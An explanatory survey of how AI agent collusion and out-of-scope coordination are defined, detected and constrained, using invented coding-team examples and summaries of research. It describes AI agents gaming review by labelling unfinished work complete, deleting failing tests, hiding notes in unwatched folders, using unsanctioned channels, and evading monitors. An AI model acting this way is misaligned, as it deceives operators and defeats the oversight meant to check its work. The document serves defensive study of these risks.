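# Defining and detecting out-of-scope coordination among deployed AI agents

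## What it means for AI agents to coordinate outside their scope

Out-of-scope coordination is joint activity among AI agents that goes beyond what the person or organisation running them permits. The subject falls between AI safety and computer security and borrows many ideas from the economics of cartels. Companies now run agents in teams whose members are meant to share information and divide up work, so an overseer cannot treat cooperation itself as a warning sign. The problem became urgent in July 2026, when agents that were meant to work in isolation coordinated through unapproved channels and broke into another company's systems (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

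### A team of four

In a simple example, four agents share one code repository, the store that holds a program's files and their history. A planner splits a new feature into tasks, and two coders, A and B, write the code. A reviewer reads each change and either approves it or sends it back, and only approved changes enter the main version of the program. Real agent teams look much like this. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes a production system with a manager, a researcher, an engineer and a reviewer, in which the reviewer's approval marks the work as complete. All messages between these agents go through the manager, partly because that makes the work easier to trace.

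Coder A finishes a function that coder B needs and uses the team's message tool to tell B what inputs the function takes. Nobody would object to this, because the company installed the tool for such messages.

Later both coders fall behind. A proposes that they label their half-written parts as complete and that B blame a failing test on the test equipment, so that the reviewer approves the change. B agrees. This coordination is out of scope even if no written rule mentions it, because the company put the reviewer there to catch unfinished work and the coders have agreed to get unfinished work past it.

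In a harder case, coder A saves a text file in a shared folder, listing what it has tried and what failed. Coder B finds the file, reads it and adds one of its own. By evening the folder holds a dozen such notes. The company set up the folder for temporary files and never said whether agents could leave notes there. The notes may be useful record-keeping, but they also let the coders exchange information where neither the planner nor the reviewer looks.

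An agent that writes a text file where other agents can read it may be coordinating as intended or starting a breach, and the file may look the same in either case. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 agents write a 100,000-line program in one repository. Each agent claimed a task by writing a text file into a shared folder, and agents stuck on a bug often kept a running document of failed approaches. Carlini designed the team to coordinate by writing files. In the training runs that OpenAI examined after its incident, unauthorised communication often began when one agent left itself a note as external memory and other agents noticed it.

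### The vocabulary

An *agent* is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents by a loop in which the model plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. Coder A, for example, edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error and edits again. Several agents whose actions or messages affect one another form a *multi-agent system*. The *operator*, here the software company, is the person or organisation that deploys the agents and decides what they are for. A single operator can, at least in principle, say what the whole team may do, but possibly nobody can when agents from several companies meet on the open internet.

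A *channel* is any route by which one agent's output can reach another, whether or not anyone built it for that purpose. The message tool and the shared folder are channels, and so is the repository's history, because B can see there what A changed. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) also count indirect routes, such as a message that travels through a third agent, and they separate the existence of a route from its use. The shared folder was a channel from the first day, but it carried communication only once B read A's file. An operator can therefore use a list of channels to see which exchanges are possible, but far fewer will have taken place.

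A *transcript* is the record of an agent's messages, tool calls and results. It can differ from what actually happened. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent says at the end of its transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. The *chain of thought* is the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. Anthropic counts it as part of the transcript, but a separate name is useful because the chain of thought may contain A's reason for telling B something. If A had written "the reviewer never opens this folder" just before saving its first note, the notes would look much more suspicious.

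A *monitor* is a person, program or model that reads agents' records and flags suspect behaviour. The reviewer in the team judges the code, not how the coders dealt with each other, so it is not a monitor.

The remaining term, *scope*, is what the operator permits the agents to do together, including their goals, actions, channels and partners. The message about the function's inputs is within scope in all these respects. The deal to get unfinished work through uses an approved channel between approved partners, but its goal is not permitted. With the notes, the goal and partners seem fine, but the channel may not be. Coordination within the scope is *sanctioned coordination*, and any other coordination is *out-of-scope coordination*, even if it is open and does no damage.

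### Coordination, secrecy, harm and breach of scope

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) find no universal definition of "collusion", but report that the word generally means secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, and that the classic examples also break some law, rule or ethical standard. Formal definitions include different elements of this meaning, and each element can occur without the others.

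Carlini's agents coordinated openly by writing files to claim tasks. This worked well and was what their operator intended, so the coordination was not out of scope.

An agent can keep secrets without coordinating outside its scope. Suppose the company gives the reviewer a set of tests and tells it to keep them from the coders. The reviewer follows its instructions, harms nobody and hides the tests without working with anyone, but a monitor that treated concealment as a sign of trouble would flag it constantly.

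In the same compiler project, agents did harm because they were not coordinating. When Carlini set them to compiling the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and then overwrote the others' changes, so sixteen agents were no better than one.

An agent can also exceed its scope without coordinating with another agent or causing harm. For example, if Coder A, working alone, rewrites another project's settings file without permission, it has exceeded its scope even if it reports the change and the new settings happen to work.

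Mixed cases are more common. Hammond and colleagues describe two simple pricing programs on Amazon in 2011 that reacted to each other's prices until both priced a biology textbook at $24 million. The prices were public and the episode did no harm, and whether such mutual reaction counts as coordination depends on the definition. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent invented a contact list that had never existed and asked another agent to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as proof that someone had corrupted a real list, and the whole group tried to recover it, although humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to recover. The agents wasted a lot of effort together, but they did so openly. In OpenAI's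 incident, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some agents committed a breach by using the unsanctioned message board, but they used it to look for the solutions that the test's designers had intended, not to cheat.

Searching for hidden messages or bad results can detect secrecy or harm, but it doesn't establish whether agents coordinated outside their scope. Scope depends on what the operator permitted, and much of that may never appear in any transcript.

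### Why checking each agent separately is not enough

An overseer watching one agent can compare each action with a list of permissions. That method is not enough for several agents because, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents."

In the simplest example, from *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), one agent contributes the digits 12, another contributes 34, and a third joins them into the access code 1234. A check that looks for complete codes in each contribution finds none. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes a less contrived case, an underwriting process that must escalate any account with three or more material exceptions to a higher authority. Several components each remove one exception, and each is entitled to make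 that judgement. Together, they bring the count below three and keep the account from being escalated, which none of them had the authority to decide.

The same thing can happen among the four agents. Suppose coders are allowed to label a test as unreliable and to delete tests with that label. A labels the test that A and B's unfinished feature fails, and B deletes it. Each transcript on its own shows routine maintenance. Even someone who reads both can't tell from them whether A and B arranged this or B was just tidying up.

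*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) proves that no monitor can detect one class of these failures if it reads one run at a time and never flags a compliant run. In this class, each of two runs is compliant taken alone, and the violation lies in the relationship between them. The monitor therefore flags neither run and misses the violation. In an experiment in the same work, nine language models screened a constructed example action by action and approved almost everything, but the same models flagged the problem when they saw both runs.

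The proof assumes that the monitor *never* flags a compliant run. It does not apply to a monitor that tolerates some false alarms, but such a monitor interferes with permitted work. Full visibility is not enough either. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) draws on earlier work in which the same action is legitimate or a violation depending on who authorised it and what objective it serves. It adds a case from a competitive multi-agent setting where a monitor missed harm done through an authorised action.

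Out-of-scope coordination is harder to identify when agents work as a team. Cooperation between competing sellers is itself suspicious, and *Colosseum* (2026) notes that researchers have typically studied collusion in competitive markets. The paper instead examines collusion in systems whose agents are meant to cooperate. In such systems, healthy teamwork also produces the frequent messages, shared files and matching choices that an investigator might look for between rival firms. Yet the operator does not want all the agents to cooperate on everything. The reviewer is useful only if it does not help the coders get their work approved, and Hammond and colleagues point out that many proposals for keeping AI safe similarly depend on AI systems not cooperating. The operator therefore wants A and B to work closely on the function, but wants the reviewer to judge it independently of them.

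### Two ways for a monitor to be wrong

A monitor can flag an exchange that the operator permits (a *false positive*, or type I error), or it can let an out-of-scope exchange pass (a miss, or type II error). Suppose the four agents have 1,000 exchanges in a month, 20 of them out of scope, and a monitor sorts them as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
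| Out of scope | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Permitted | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The *false-positive rate* is the share of permitted cases that the monitor wrongly flags, here 49 out of 980, or 5%. The monitor also misses 4 of the 20 bad cases, or 20%. Of its 65 flags, 49 are false, about three in four, because permitted cases far outnumber bad ones. A 5% false-positive rate therefore doesn't mean that 95% of flags are right. If only 2 exchanges in 1,000 were out of scope, the same monitor would raise about 50 false alarms for every one or two real catches.

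Many monitors produce a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. A lower threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the monitor scores a random bad case above a random good one. Suppose a monitor scores two out-of-scope exchanges 0.9 and 0.4, and three permitted ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair an out-of-scope exchange with a permitted one, and the out-of-scope exchange scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

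A detector that ranks cases well can still fail to flag many of the bad ones. Rose and colleagues cite a follow-up study of probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. When colluding agents knew someone was monitoring them, the probes still ranked cases about as well as before, but the share of bad cases that scored above a fixed threshold could fall sharply.

All of these figures also depend on someone first sorting the 1,000 exchanges into permitted and out of scope. Suppose that 30 of the 49 false alarms were notes in the shared folder and that, when first asked about them, the company decides it never meant to allow them. Reclassifying those 30 gives 50 out-of-scope exchanges, of which the monitor caught 46, and 950 permitted ones, of which it flagged 19. Without any change to the monitor, its false-positive rate drops from 5% to 2% and its miss rate from 20% to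 8%.

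## How researchers define unwanted coordination

Researchers define unwanted coordination differently, but most call it collusion. Hammond and colleagues explain why the usual sense of that word, secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, fits AI systems poorly. It is hard to say that a simple trading program intends anything, and existing law may not cover what such programs do together. Firms that fix prices would also normally compete, whereas AI agents can share a goal and still cooperate in ways nobody wants. They therefore use "AI collusion" for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems.

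That definition covers the two coders who agreed to get unfinished work past the reviewer, although they were never rivals. It doesn't specify whose wishes count or how an observer would know them. Other definitions add requirements that make them easier to check, but each requirement also excludes some cases.

Collusion is usually defined as several actors coordinating to depart from prescribed rules or norms in order to gain an advantage at others' expense, according to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026). *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* uses a much looser definition, in which an agent colludes if it fails to keep to its assigned role because of its interactions with other agents. A reviewer agent that approved weak code because a coder agent had praised its judgement would meet this definition, even if the coder had no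 ulterior motive. The looser definition requires a clearly assigned role, but not secrecy, gain or a victim.

### Gain at a victim's expense

Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed a formal definition of collusion that later papers have adopted or argued with. According to Rose and colleagues, the definition started from three parts of the word's ordinary meaning: a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and mutual benefit at others' expense. Foxabbott and colleagues kept only the third. They dropped secrecy because the harm is the same whether or not the agents hide what they do, and intention because they did not want to assume that artificial systems have intentions.

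The definition applies to a partially observable stochastic game, a model in which several players act step by step, see only part of the situation and collect rewards. A joint policy $\pi$ describes how all the players choose their actions, and $U^i(\pi)$ is the total reward that player $i$ can expect under it, with later rewards counting for less. A second joint policy $\pi'$ is *weakly collusive* relative to $\pi$ if there are at least two colluders, forming a group $C$, and at least one victim, in a separate group $V$, such that

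$$U^j(\pi') > U^j(\pi) \text{ for every } j \in C, \qquad U^i(\pi') < U^i(\pi) \text{ for every } i \in V.$$

*Strong collusion* also requires that both policies are Nash equilibria, meaning that no player could gain by changing its own policy alone. Strong collusion can therefore last even if the colluders don't trust each other.

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) applies the weak version to a bluffing card game with four language-model players. The baseline $\pi$ was play without secret tools, and $\pi'$ was play after two players had accepted a private message channel. The pair's average reward per game rose from 10.33 to 31.80, while the other players' average fell from 3.89 to 3.06, so both inequalities held. The paper does not test for strong collusion, because language models do not necessarily play equilibria and checking would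 have required further analysis.

The inequalities include no terms for messages, agreement or awareness, so if two players happened to develop habits that raised their own rewards and lowered a third player's, those habits would be weakly collusive. Whether habits count as collusive also depends on the baseline, which was easy to choose in the card game because the researchers could withhold the tool.

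Not all researchers assume that collusion harms someone. *Manipulating Scrip Systems* (2009) studies agents that pay one another for services in an artificial currency, and it uses "collusion" for groups whose members share money and serve each other's requests. According to the paper, this should leave everyone better off in most such systems, including outsiders, who get more chances to work. Such a group would not be colluding under the definition of Foxabbott and colleagues.

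### Secrecy or communication

*When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) keeps the secrecy requirement that Foxabbott's group dropped. Its definition covers two or more agents that secretly coordinate in ways that depart from the system designer's intended rules. The agents must also aim to subvert goals such as fairness, safety or efficiency, and benefit at others' expense.

This fits the threat the researchers wanted to study. They simulated a social network and an online marketplace, by default with 900 ordinary agents and 100 malicious ones whose purpose was to spread misinformation or commit fraud. Because the researchers had assigned the malicious intent, they didn't have to infer it. The set-up also required secrecy. The malicious agents had to avoid acting so often or so strangely that anyone would spot them at once, and in some runs the platform banned those it identified.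 A company monitoring its own team of coding agents can't assume either malicious intent or secrecy.

Rose and colleagues leave secrecy out of their definition and require communication instead. They base this position on several objections to Foxabbott's definition. That definition is meant to avoid relying on intention, but it requires a utility function for each agent, and it is unclear whether language models have coherent utilities. This matters little in a card game, where the designer assigns the points, but a deployed coding agent has no official payoff. The definition also uses fixed lists of colluders and victims, although agents can change roles during an episode. In the Hugging Face incident, the harm fell on an outside company and no agent ended up worse off. Finally, they argue that agents that never communicate, even implicitly, are merely coordinating or cooperating.

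Under one definition, an outside party such as the operator sorts actions into harmful and acceptable ones. A group of two or more agents colludes at a given time if all its members have communicated with each other by then and all take the harmful action. Observing another agent's earlier actions counts as communication.

They originally included a further condition, causality, which required that the agents would not have taken the harmful action without the communication. Testing this means rerunning events with a message removed, which an investigator often can't do, so they settled for a correlation between communication and harmful action. They mention Granger causality, which checks whether earlier messages help predict later harmful actions, as a possible stronger test.

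The formal version of the definition doesn't require that communication cause the rule-breaking, which matters a lot in a team that is supposed to talk. Coders A and B exchange messages all day, so they always meet the communication condition. If each independently broke the same rule, the formal version would classify them as a colluding group.

### A measurable shortfall

*Colosseum* defines collusion using the difference between two scores. It models a task as a distributed constraint optimisation problem, in which each agent controls some of the choices and a stated formula scores the complete set. This deliberately simple model makes the intended goal explicit and lets an auditor calculate what different choices would have scored without rerunning the agents. Because the agents choose only once, delayed effects can't confound the result.

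Let $x$ be the complete set of choices. The *nominal objective* $F_n(x)$ is the score that the operator wants the team to maximise. The *coalition* $S$ is a group of at least two agents that can coordinate their choices, written $\tilde{x}_S$. The other agents' choices, $\bar{x}_{-S}$, stay at a baseline, such as what those agents would do if nobody colluded. The reference solution is $x_n^*$. For a threshold $\Delta > 0$, the coalition is *Δ-collusive* if

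$$F_n(x_n^*) - F_n(\tilde{x}_S \oplus \bar{x}_{-S}) \ge \Delta,$$

where $\oplus$ joins the two sets of choices into one. The left-hand side is the *regret*, the amount by which the result falls short of the reference under the stated objective.

Suppose that A and B must each take one ticket, or listed piece of work. Two tickets are important, a security fix and a failing test, and two are trivial. A is good at the fix and B at the test. The company gives a coder 6 points for its speciality, 4 for the other important ticket and 2 for a trivial one. The coders also have a hidden objective, $F_c$, which is free time. A coder has one hour left after its speciality, none after the other important ticket and five after a trivial one. (The numbers are invented.)

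| Choices | $F_n$ (points) | $F_c$ (free hours) |
|---|---|---|
| A takes the fix, B takes the test | 12 | 2 |
| A takes the test, B takes the fix | 8 | 0 |
| One takes its speciality, the other a trivial ticket | 8 | 6 |
| Both take trivial tickets | 4 | 10 |

If A and B agree to take the trivial tickets, the team scores 4 instead of 12. The regret is 8, so the pair is Δ-collusive for any threshold up to 8.

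In practice, nobody may know the best possible score, so *Colosseum* lets the reference be the team's score in normal operation, under the same procedure but without collusion. If the coders usually mix up their specialities and score 8, the same deal causes a shortfall of only 4 against this reference, and at a threshold of 5 it no longer counts as collusion.

Agents may also be only partly disloyal, for instance because a persuasive message has swayed them a little. To describe this, the paper gives each agent $i$ a weight $\lambda_i$ between 0 and 1 and writes its effective objective as

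$$F_{\lambda_i}(x) = (1-\lambda_i)\,F_n(x) + \lambda_i\,F_c(x).$$

The weight ranges from 0, where an agent cares only about the intended objective, to 1, where it cares only about the hidden one. If both coders have a weight of 0.25, doing their proper jobs is worth 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 2 = 9.5 and the trivial tickets are worth 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 10 = 5.5, so they do their jobs. If both have a weight of 0.75, their jobs are worth 4.5 and the trivial tickets 8.5, so they choose the tickets. Their choice changes at a weight of 0.5, where both options are worth 7.

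λ is an auditor's shorthand for how strongly agents behave *as if* they favoured the hidden objective; the agents themselves don't calculate it. The paper distinguishes the *specified* λ, which the agents' instructions call for, from the *empirical* λ, which their messages and actions suggest. In *unprompted collusion*, the specified λ is zero but the empirical λ is above zero, because the agents behave as if they favoured the hidden objective although nobody told them to pursue it. Using its measure of actions, *Colosseum* reports unprompted collusion for more than half of the 19 models it tested with a private channel. In *attempted collusion*, the specified λ is above zero because the agents have instructions to collude, but the empirical λ stays near zero because they fail to do so.

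The empirical λ can be a very rough estimate. If coders A and B both take trivial tickets, their choices are consistent with any λ above 0.5, but equally consistent with a λ of zero if both misread the ticket list.

A coalition can also benefit itself without lowering the total, in which case the regret is zero. For such cases the paper allows other measures in place of $F_n$, including *coalition advantage*. An auditor first calculates each agent's shortfall, which is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice. Coalition advantage is the average shortfall among outsiders minus the average among coalition members. Because each shortfall is calculated with everyone else's choices fixed, the measure can miss gains the coalition has made at outsiders' expense. If the members have already taken all the good tickets, an outsider has nothing better to switch to and so has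 no shortfall.

### Explicit, tacit and enforced collusion

Collusion is commonly called *explicit* if the parties communicate with each other and *tacit* if they don't. Ren and colleagues include both, and say tacit coordination can emerge from shared incentives or from agents adapting to each other's behaviour. Hammond and colleagues doubt that the distinction will hold for AI agents, whose communication can look very different from human communication. They also point out that agents' decisions can become correlated through a common cause. For example, two copies of one model may pick the same ticket because they are copies.

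"Tacit" also has a second meaning. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) has a rubric for labelling messages between agents that sell to customers. A message is explicit collusion if it proposes or accepts specific terms for the retail side of the business, such as a price floor, and would harm outsiders. It is tacit collusion if it uses indirect or coded language to signal retail coordination, and a reasonable competitor would change its retail strategy in response. The test for tacit collusion doesn't mention harm. Because tacit collusion is a kind of message here, counts of it can't be compared with counts from a study of agents that exchange no messages. The rubric also lists what is allowed, such as competitors pooling their orders to suppliers, which it labels "neutral".

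Economists often care less about whether firms exchange messages than about whether they punish price cuts. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) argues that high prices are collusive only if rivals punish a firm that undercuts them. To test for this, Tran and Yu copy a running market, force one agent in the copy to cut its price, and observe how its rival responds. If both firms charge 1.81 and the deviator drops to 1.63, a rival that also drops to 1.63 has matched the full cut. In their pricing game, even a firm that only maximises its current profit matches between 29% and 44% of a cut. To count as punishment, the rival's response must therefore be stronger than that, and the cut must not raise the deviator's profit.

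Tran and Yu found that agents with different training could earn the same cartel-level profits when paired with copies of themselves. Only one kind responded to price cuts, and it enforced the high price in only four of nine training runs. They stress this difference because an enforced cartel calls for a different remedy from agents that have misread their market. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) counts behavior as collusion only if the players follow a plan that includes a punishment for anyone who departs from it, and a third party is worse off than under ordinary competition.

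Requiring enforcement makes sense in a market, where each cartel member is tempted to undercut the others, but it fits the two coders poorly. With a weight of 0.75 on free time, A prefers a trivial ticket whatever B does, so the two can keep up their arrangement without any threat of punishment.

### The same cases under each definition

To compare the definitions, suppose a third coder, C, joins the team and the company tells all three to share the good tickets evenly. In a normal run each earns 6 points, 18 in total. Four things might then happen:

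- A private deal. A and B agree in private messages to keep the best tickets for themselves. They earn 8 points each and C earns 2, so the total is still 18.
- Two blunders. A and B each misread the list, without consulting anyone, and take trivial tickets. They earn 2 points each, and the total falls to 10.
- A shared draft. The company wants independent attempts at one fix so that it can compare them, and it forbids the coders to share drafts. A posts its draft in the team channel anyway, where everyone can see it, and B borrows from it. Nobody's points change.
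- A silent split. A and B exchange no messages, but each can see in the ticket history what the other prefers and leaves those tickets alone. The best tickets keep going to the two of them. They earn 7 points each, and C, left with work it does badly, earns 1. The total falls to 15.

The table treats an agent's points as its payoff.

| Definition | Private deal | Two blunders | Shared draft | Silent split |
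|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* | Yes | No | Only if the company's loss counts | Yes |
| *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if watching counts as interaction |
| Foxabbott and colleagues (weak) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ren and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes, if unannounced counts as secret |
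| Rose and colleagues | Yes, if the operator calls it harmful | Yes, if they had ever exchanged messages and the operator calls it harmful | Yes, if the operator calls it harmful | Yes, if the operator calls it harmful |
| *Colosseum*, using $F_n$ | No | Yes, unless the reference run has the same blunders | No | Yes |
| *Colosseum*, using coalition advantage | Yes, if C had a better ticket open to it | No | No | Yes, if C had a better ticket open to it |
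| Tran and Yu | Only if enforced | No | No | Only if enforced |

Requiring intent would exclude mistakes, but the formal definitions don't require it. Reid and colleagues say they use "colluding" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying intent. *Colosseum* describes collusion as coordination by a coalition, but its inequality contains only scores, so two agents can satisfy it by making a bad enough mistake. Using a normal run as the reference helps when agents make the same mistakes in every run, because those mistakes lower both scores, but it doesn't help with a one-off mistake.

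Ren and colleagues would not count the shared draft as unwanted coordination, because their definition requires secrecy and A hid nothing. Rule-breakers have a reason to hide on a platform that has known rules and regularly bans people. But an agent on a company's own team may not know that it is breaking a rule, in which case it has no reason to hide.

If weak collusion requires a victim, the definition must settle who can be one. In the earlier example, A and B deliberately agreed to take trivial tickets, but it is unclear whether this was weakly collusive. Both coders lost if payoffs are measured in points and gained if they are measured in free hours, but in the second case the only loser was the company, which isn't a player in the game. Including the company as a player with $F_n$ as its payoff makes the deal weakly collusive. Rose and colleagues' objections about unknown utilities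 and victims outside the game therefore matter even in a case this small. Their own solution leaves the operator to specify which actions are harmful.

With a measurable loss, two auditors who use the same formula will get the same answer, but the formula may leave out something the company cares about. The shared draft deprived the company of an independent second attempt, and $F_n$ did not measure that loss. The company could subtract 5 points whenever two attempts share code, which would make A and B Δ-collusive for any threshold up to 5, though someone would have to think of that penalty before the agents started work. "Unwanted cooperation" and failure to keep to a role both cover the shared draft without a penalty because they refer directly to what the operator wanted, but neither definition gives auditors a way to find that out.

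## How operators specify what agents may do together

An operator's rules for what agents may do together are rarely all in one place. Some are in the instructions that open each agent's prompt, and others are in the settings that control its tools. There may also be rules about messaging and delegating work, and a list of situations in which an agent must ask a person. Software can enforce some of these rules very reliably, but they are mostly the ones least related to why the agents are working together.

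### Instructions and permissions

The software company might tell coder A: "Write code for the tasks the planner gives you, and work with the other coder." This kind of scope is easy to write but hard to check. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of "Handle my travel", which sets no spending limit and leaves open whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket. "Work with the other coder" is equally vague. The company meant it to cover messages about a function's inputs, but the wording doesn't exclude a deal to get unfinished work past the reviewer.

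Reid and colleagues, in the Australian report of August 2026, call the difference between what someone meant by an instruction and how an agent interprets it the *specification-execution gap*. They recommend giving each agent an explicit role for each task, because agents can drift from their task in long interactions. They also recommend *structured handoffs*, in which agents pass work on by filling in set fields instead of writing free text. In their example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney, and the chatbot forwards the request as a sentence. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, so it books business class from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had used a form, the fields for airport and cabin class would have been empty, and the booking agent would have stopped to ask for those details.

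A program can detect an empty field, but not whether an agent has filled it in truthfully. For example, a form with a "status" field would have accepted "complete" from coder A.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) argues that prompts alone are an incomplete way to set scope, because users give wrong instructions, outsiders can plant instructions in the material an agent reads (*prompt injection*), and prompts are hard to audit. The paper proposes translating prompts into structured permissions that machines can read and people can review. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that if the agent's own model does the translating, a manipulated prompt could lead the model to grant itself more authority. Asking the user to approve a proposed scope reduces this problem but gives the user more work.

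Permissions on tools and data are much easier to enforce. The company can let the reviewer read the code without changing it, and can lock the coders out of the folder that holds the reviewer's tests. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends that operators give each agent only the tools and data its task needs, and that they block a tool outright rather than tell the agent not to use it. Dividing work among specialised agents helps because the operator can then set each one's permissions separately.

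Such permissions don't specify what an agent may use its access for. Coder A may write to the shared folder, and the system can record that it did, but a permission check treats a temporary file and a note to B the same way. According to *Overlaying Governance* (2026), it is difficult to constrain everything an agent might do and easier to constrain which resources it can reach. That is probably why so many of these instruments are lists of resources.

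### Messages, delegation and approval

An operator can also decide which agents may contact each other. In *SAGA* (2025), a security design for agents that act for different users, each user registers an agent along with a policy on which other agents may start a conversation with it. A central provider checks this policy before helping one agent reach another, and issues a limited number of single-use keys for making contact. IMDA's two sample controls for interactions between agents are replacing free text with structured data and limiting shared memory. Reid and colleagues suggest restricting agents to a list of monitored channels.

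When an operator lists the permitted senders, recipients, channels and formats, a program can check every message against the list. It can't reliably check what a message is meant to achieve, and it will miss exchanges that take a route not on the list. For example, if the operator barred agent A from messaging agent B, B could still read a file A wrote. Strict formats can also hinder legitimate work, because coding agents that can't write free text will struggle to explain an unusual bug.

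Delegation rules govern what one agent may pass on to another. Most designs let authority shrink on the way but never grow. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, state this exactly. Each authorisation covers an action $a$ on a resource $r$, for at most $b$ calls, until time $e$, and its holder may pass it along a chain of at most $d$ further agents. The version that the next agent receives, marked with primes, is valid only if

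$$a' = a,\quad r' = r,\quad b' \le b,\quad e' \le e,\quad d' < d.$$

Suppose the planner may read a customer's bug report five times in the next ten minutes, with $d = 1$. It can let coder A read the report twice in the next five minutes, with $d' = 0$, so A can't pass this permission on to B. *CAPMAS* (2026) does something similar with digital credentials, which agents can restrict further when they pass them on. *Overlaying Governance* adds other types of delegation, including one that takes effect only if several parties approve it. Operators also need a rule for withdrawing authority. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system in which an agent that received access from two sources keeps it until both have withdrawn it.

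Common software for building agents mostly leaves developers to specify what agents may do together. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examined four widely used frameworks and found that three had no built-in limits on delegated authority, while the fourth had partial ones. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells such controls. They also simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised helper that had inherited its parent's credential could reach all 8,100, while one with narrowed authority could reach 1.5 on average. The exact ratio depends on the invented environment, but the more important finding is that the number of actions a compromised helper can reach grows with the size of a company's systems if it inherits its parent's credential, and doesn't if its authority is narrowed.

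Narrowing authority doesn't prevent the *confused deputy* problem, in which an agent that lacks a permission asks another agent that has it to act on its behalf. If coder A may not delete tests but the reviewer may, A can ask the reviewer to delete one. Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to this because the models tend to treat incoming requests as legitimate. They want each agent to check, at the time of every privileged action, that the operator authorizes the request. IMDA recommends that authority generally not be transferable. In either case, a program can confirm that the reviewer is able to delete the test, but whether the reviewer should delete it for A depends on why A asked.

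Finally, the operator can list the actions that an agent must ask a person to approve. IMDA suggests including high-stakes and irreversible actions, as well as unusual ones, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. It also suggests refusing an action by default if nobody is available to approve it or if no approval rule covers it. In one of its case studies, the automation company Dayos sorted its internal IT tickets by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent resolves the safest 60% of tickets by itself. An engineer must approve the fix for another 30%, and the agent doesn't handle the rest.

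A program can easily detect a payment above $500 or the deletion of a file, but it can detect "unusual" actions only by comparing them with someone's idea of what is usual. A recorded approval shows that a person clicked a button, but they may not have understood the request, so IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject requests and how quickly they answer. None of these triggers would have caught the coders' deal, because labelling work as complete costs little, can be reversed and is ordinary.

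### A rule in a policy language

*AgentCap* includes a language in which operators can write rules that a program can enforce. The following invented rules use its syntax to describe the reviewer's right to approve a change.

```
grant approve_change {
  action: write
  resource: "repo/approvals"
  intent: [approve_assigned_work]
  trust: >= 0.8
  requires: [run_tests]
  ttl: 30s
  budget: 1
  deny_groups: [reviewing]
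  bound_params: [change_id]
}

deny_combination separate_review {
  writing + reviewing
}
```

Suppose the planner assigns change 41 to the reviewer. Before approving it, the reviewer must request permission and declare a purpose from the `intent` list. A policy engine outside the model checks that the reviewer's trust score is high enough and that it already has permission to run the tests. If the request passes, the engine issues a signed token that is good for one approval within 30 seconds, and a separate gateway checks the token before the approval goes through.

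The `bound_params` line protects the change number. Suppose coder B writes in a code comment that change 44 is also ready and should be approved. If the reviewer tries to approve 44, the engine refuses, because that number appears only in text the company has marked as untrusted.

The refusal also lowers the reviewer's trust score. Under the paper's default settings, the score starts at 0.8 and loses 30% with each refusal, so it drops to 0.56, below the threshold in this rule. Each normal outcome closes only 1% of the remaining gap to 1, so the reviewer would need 79 of them before it could approve anything again. If the reviewer kept trying instead, two more refusals would bring the score to 0.27, and the default settings would cut off all its permissions. An operator could easily write a threshold like this without noticing the consequence.

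The second block prevents an agent from holding permission to write code and permission to approve it at the same time. The first block names no role, so in this example only the second keeps a coder from approving changes. A coder whose permission to write code had expired might therefore be able to get permission to approve it.

The deal between A and B passes all these checks if the reviewer believes B's excuse for the failing test. The declared purpose is on the list, but the model declares that purpose itself. The `requires` line shows that the reviewer had permission to run the tests, not that it ran them or that they passed.

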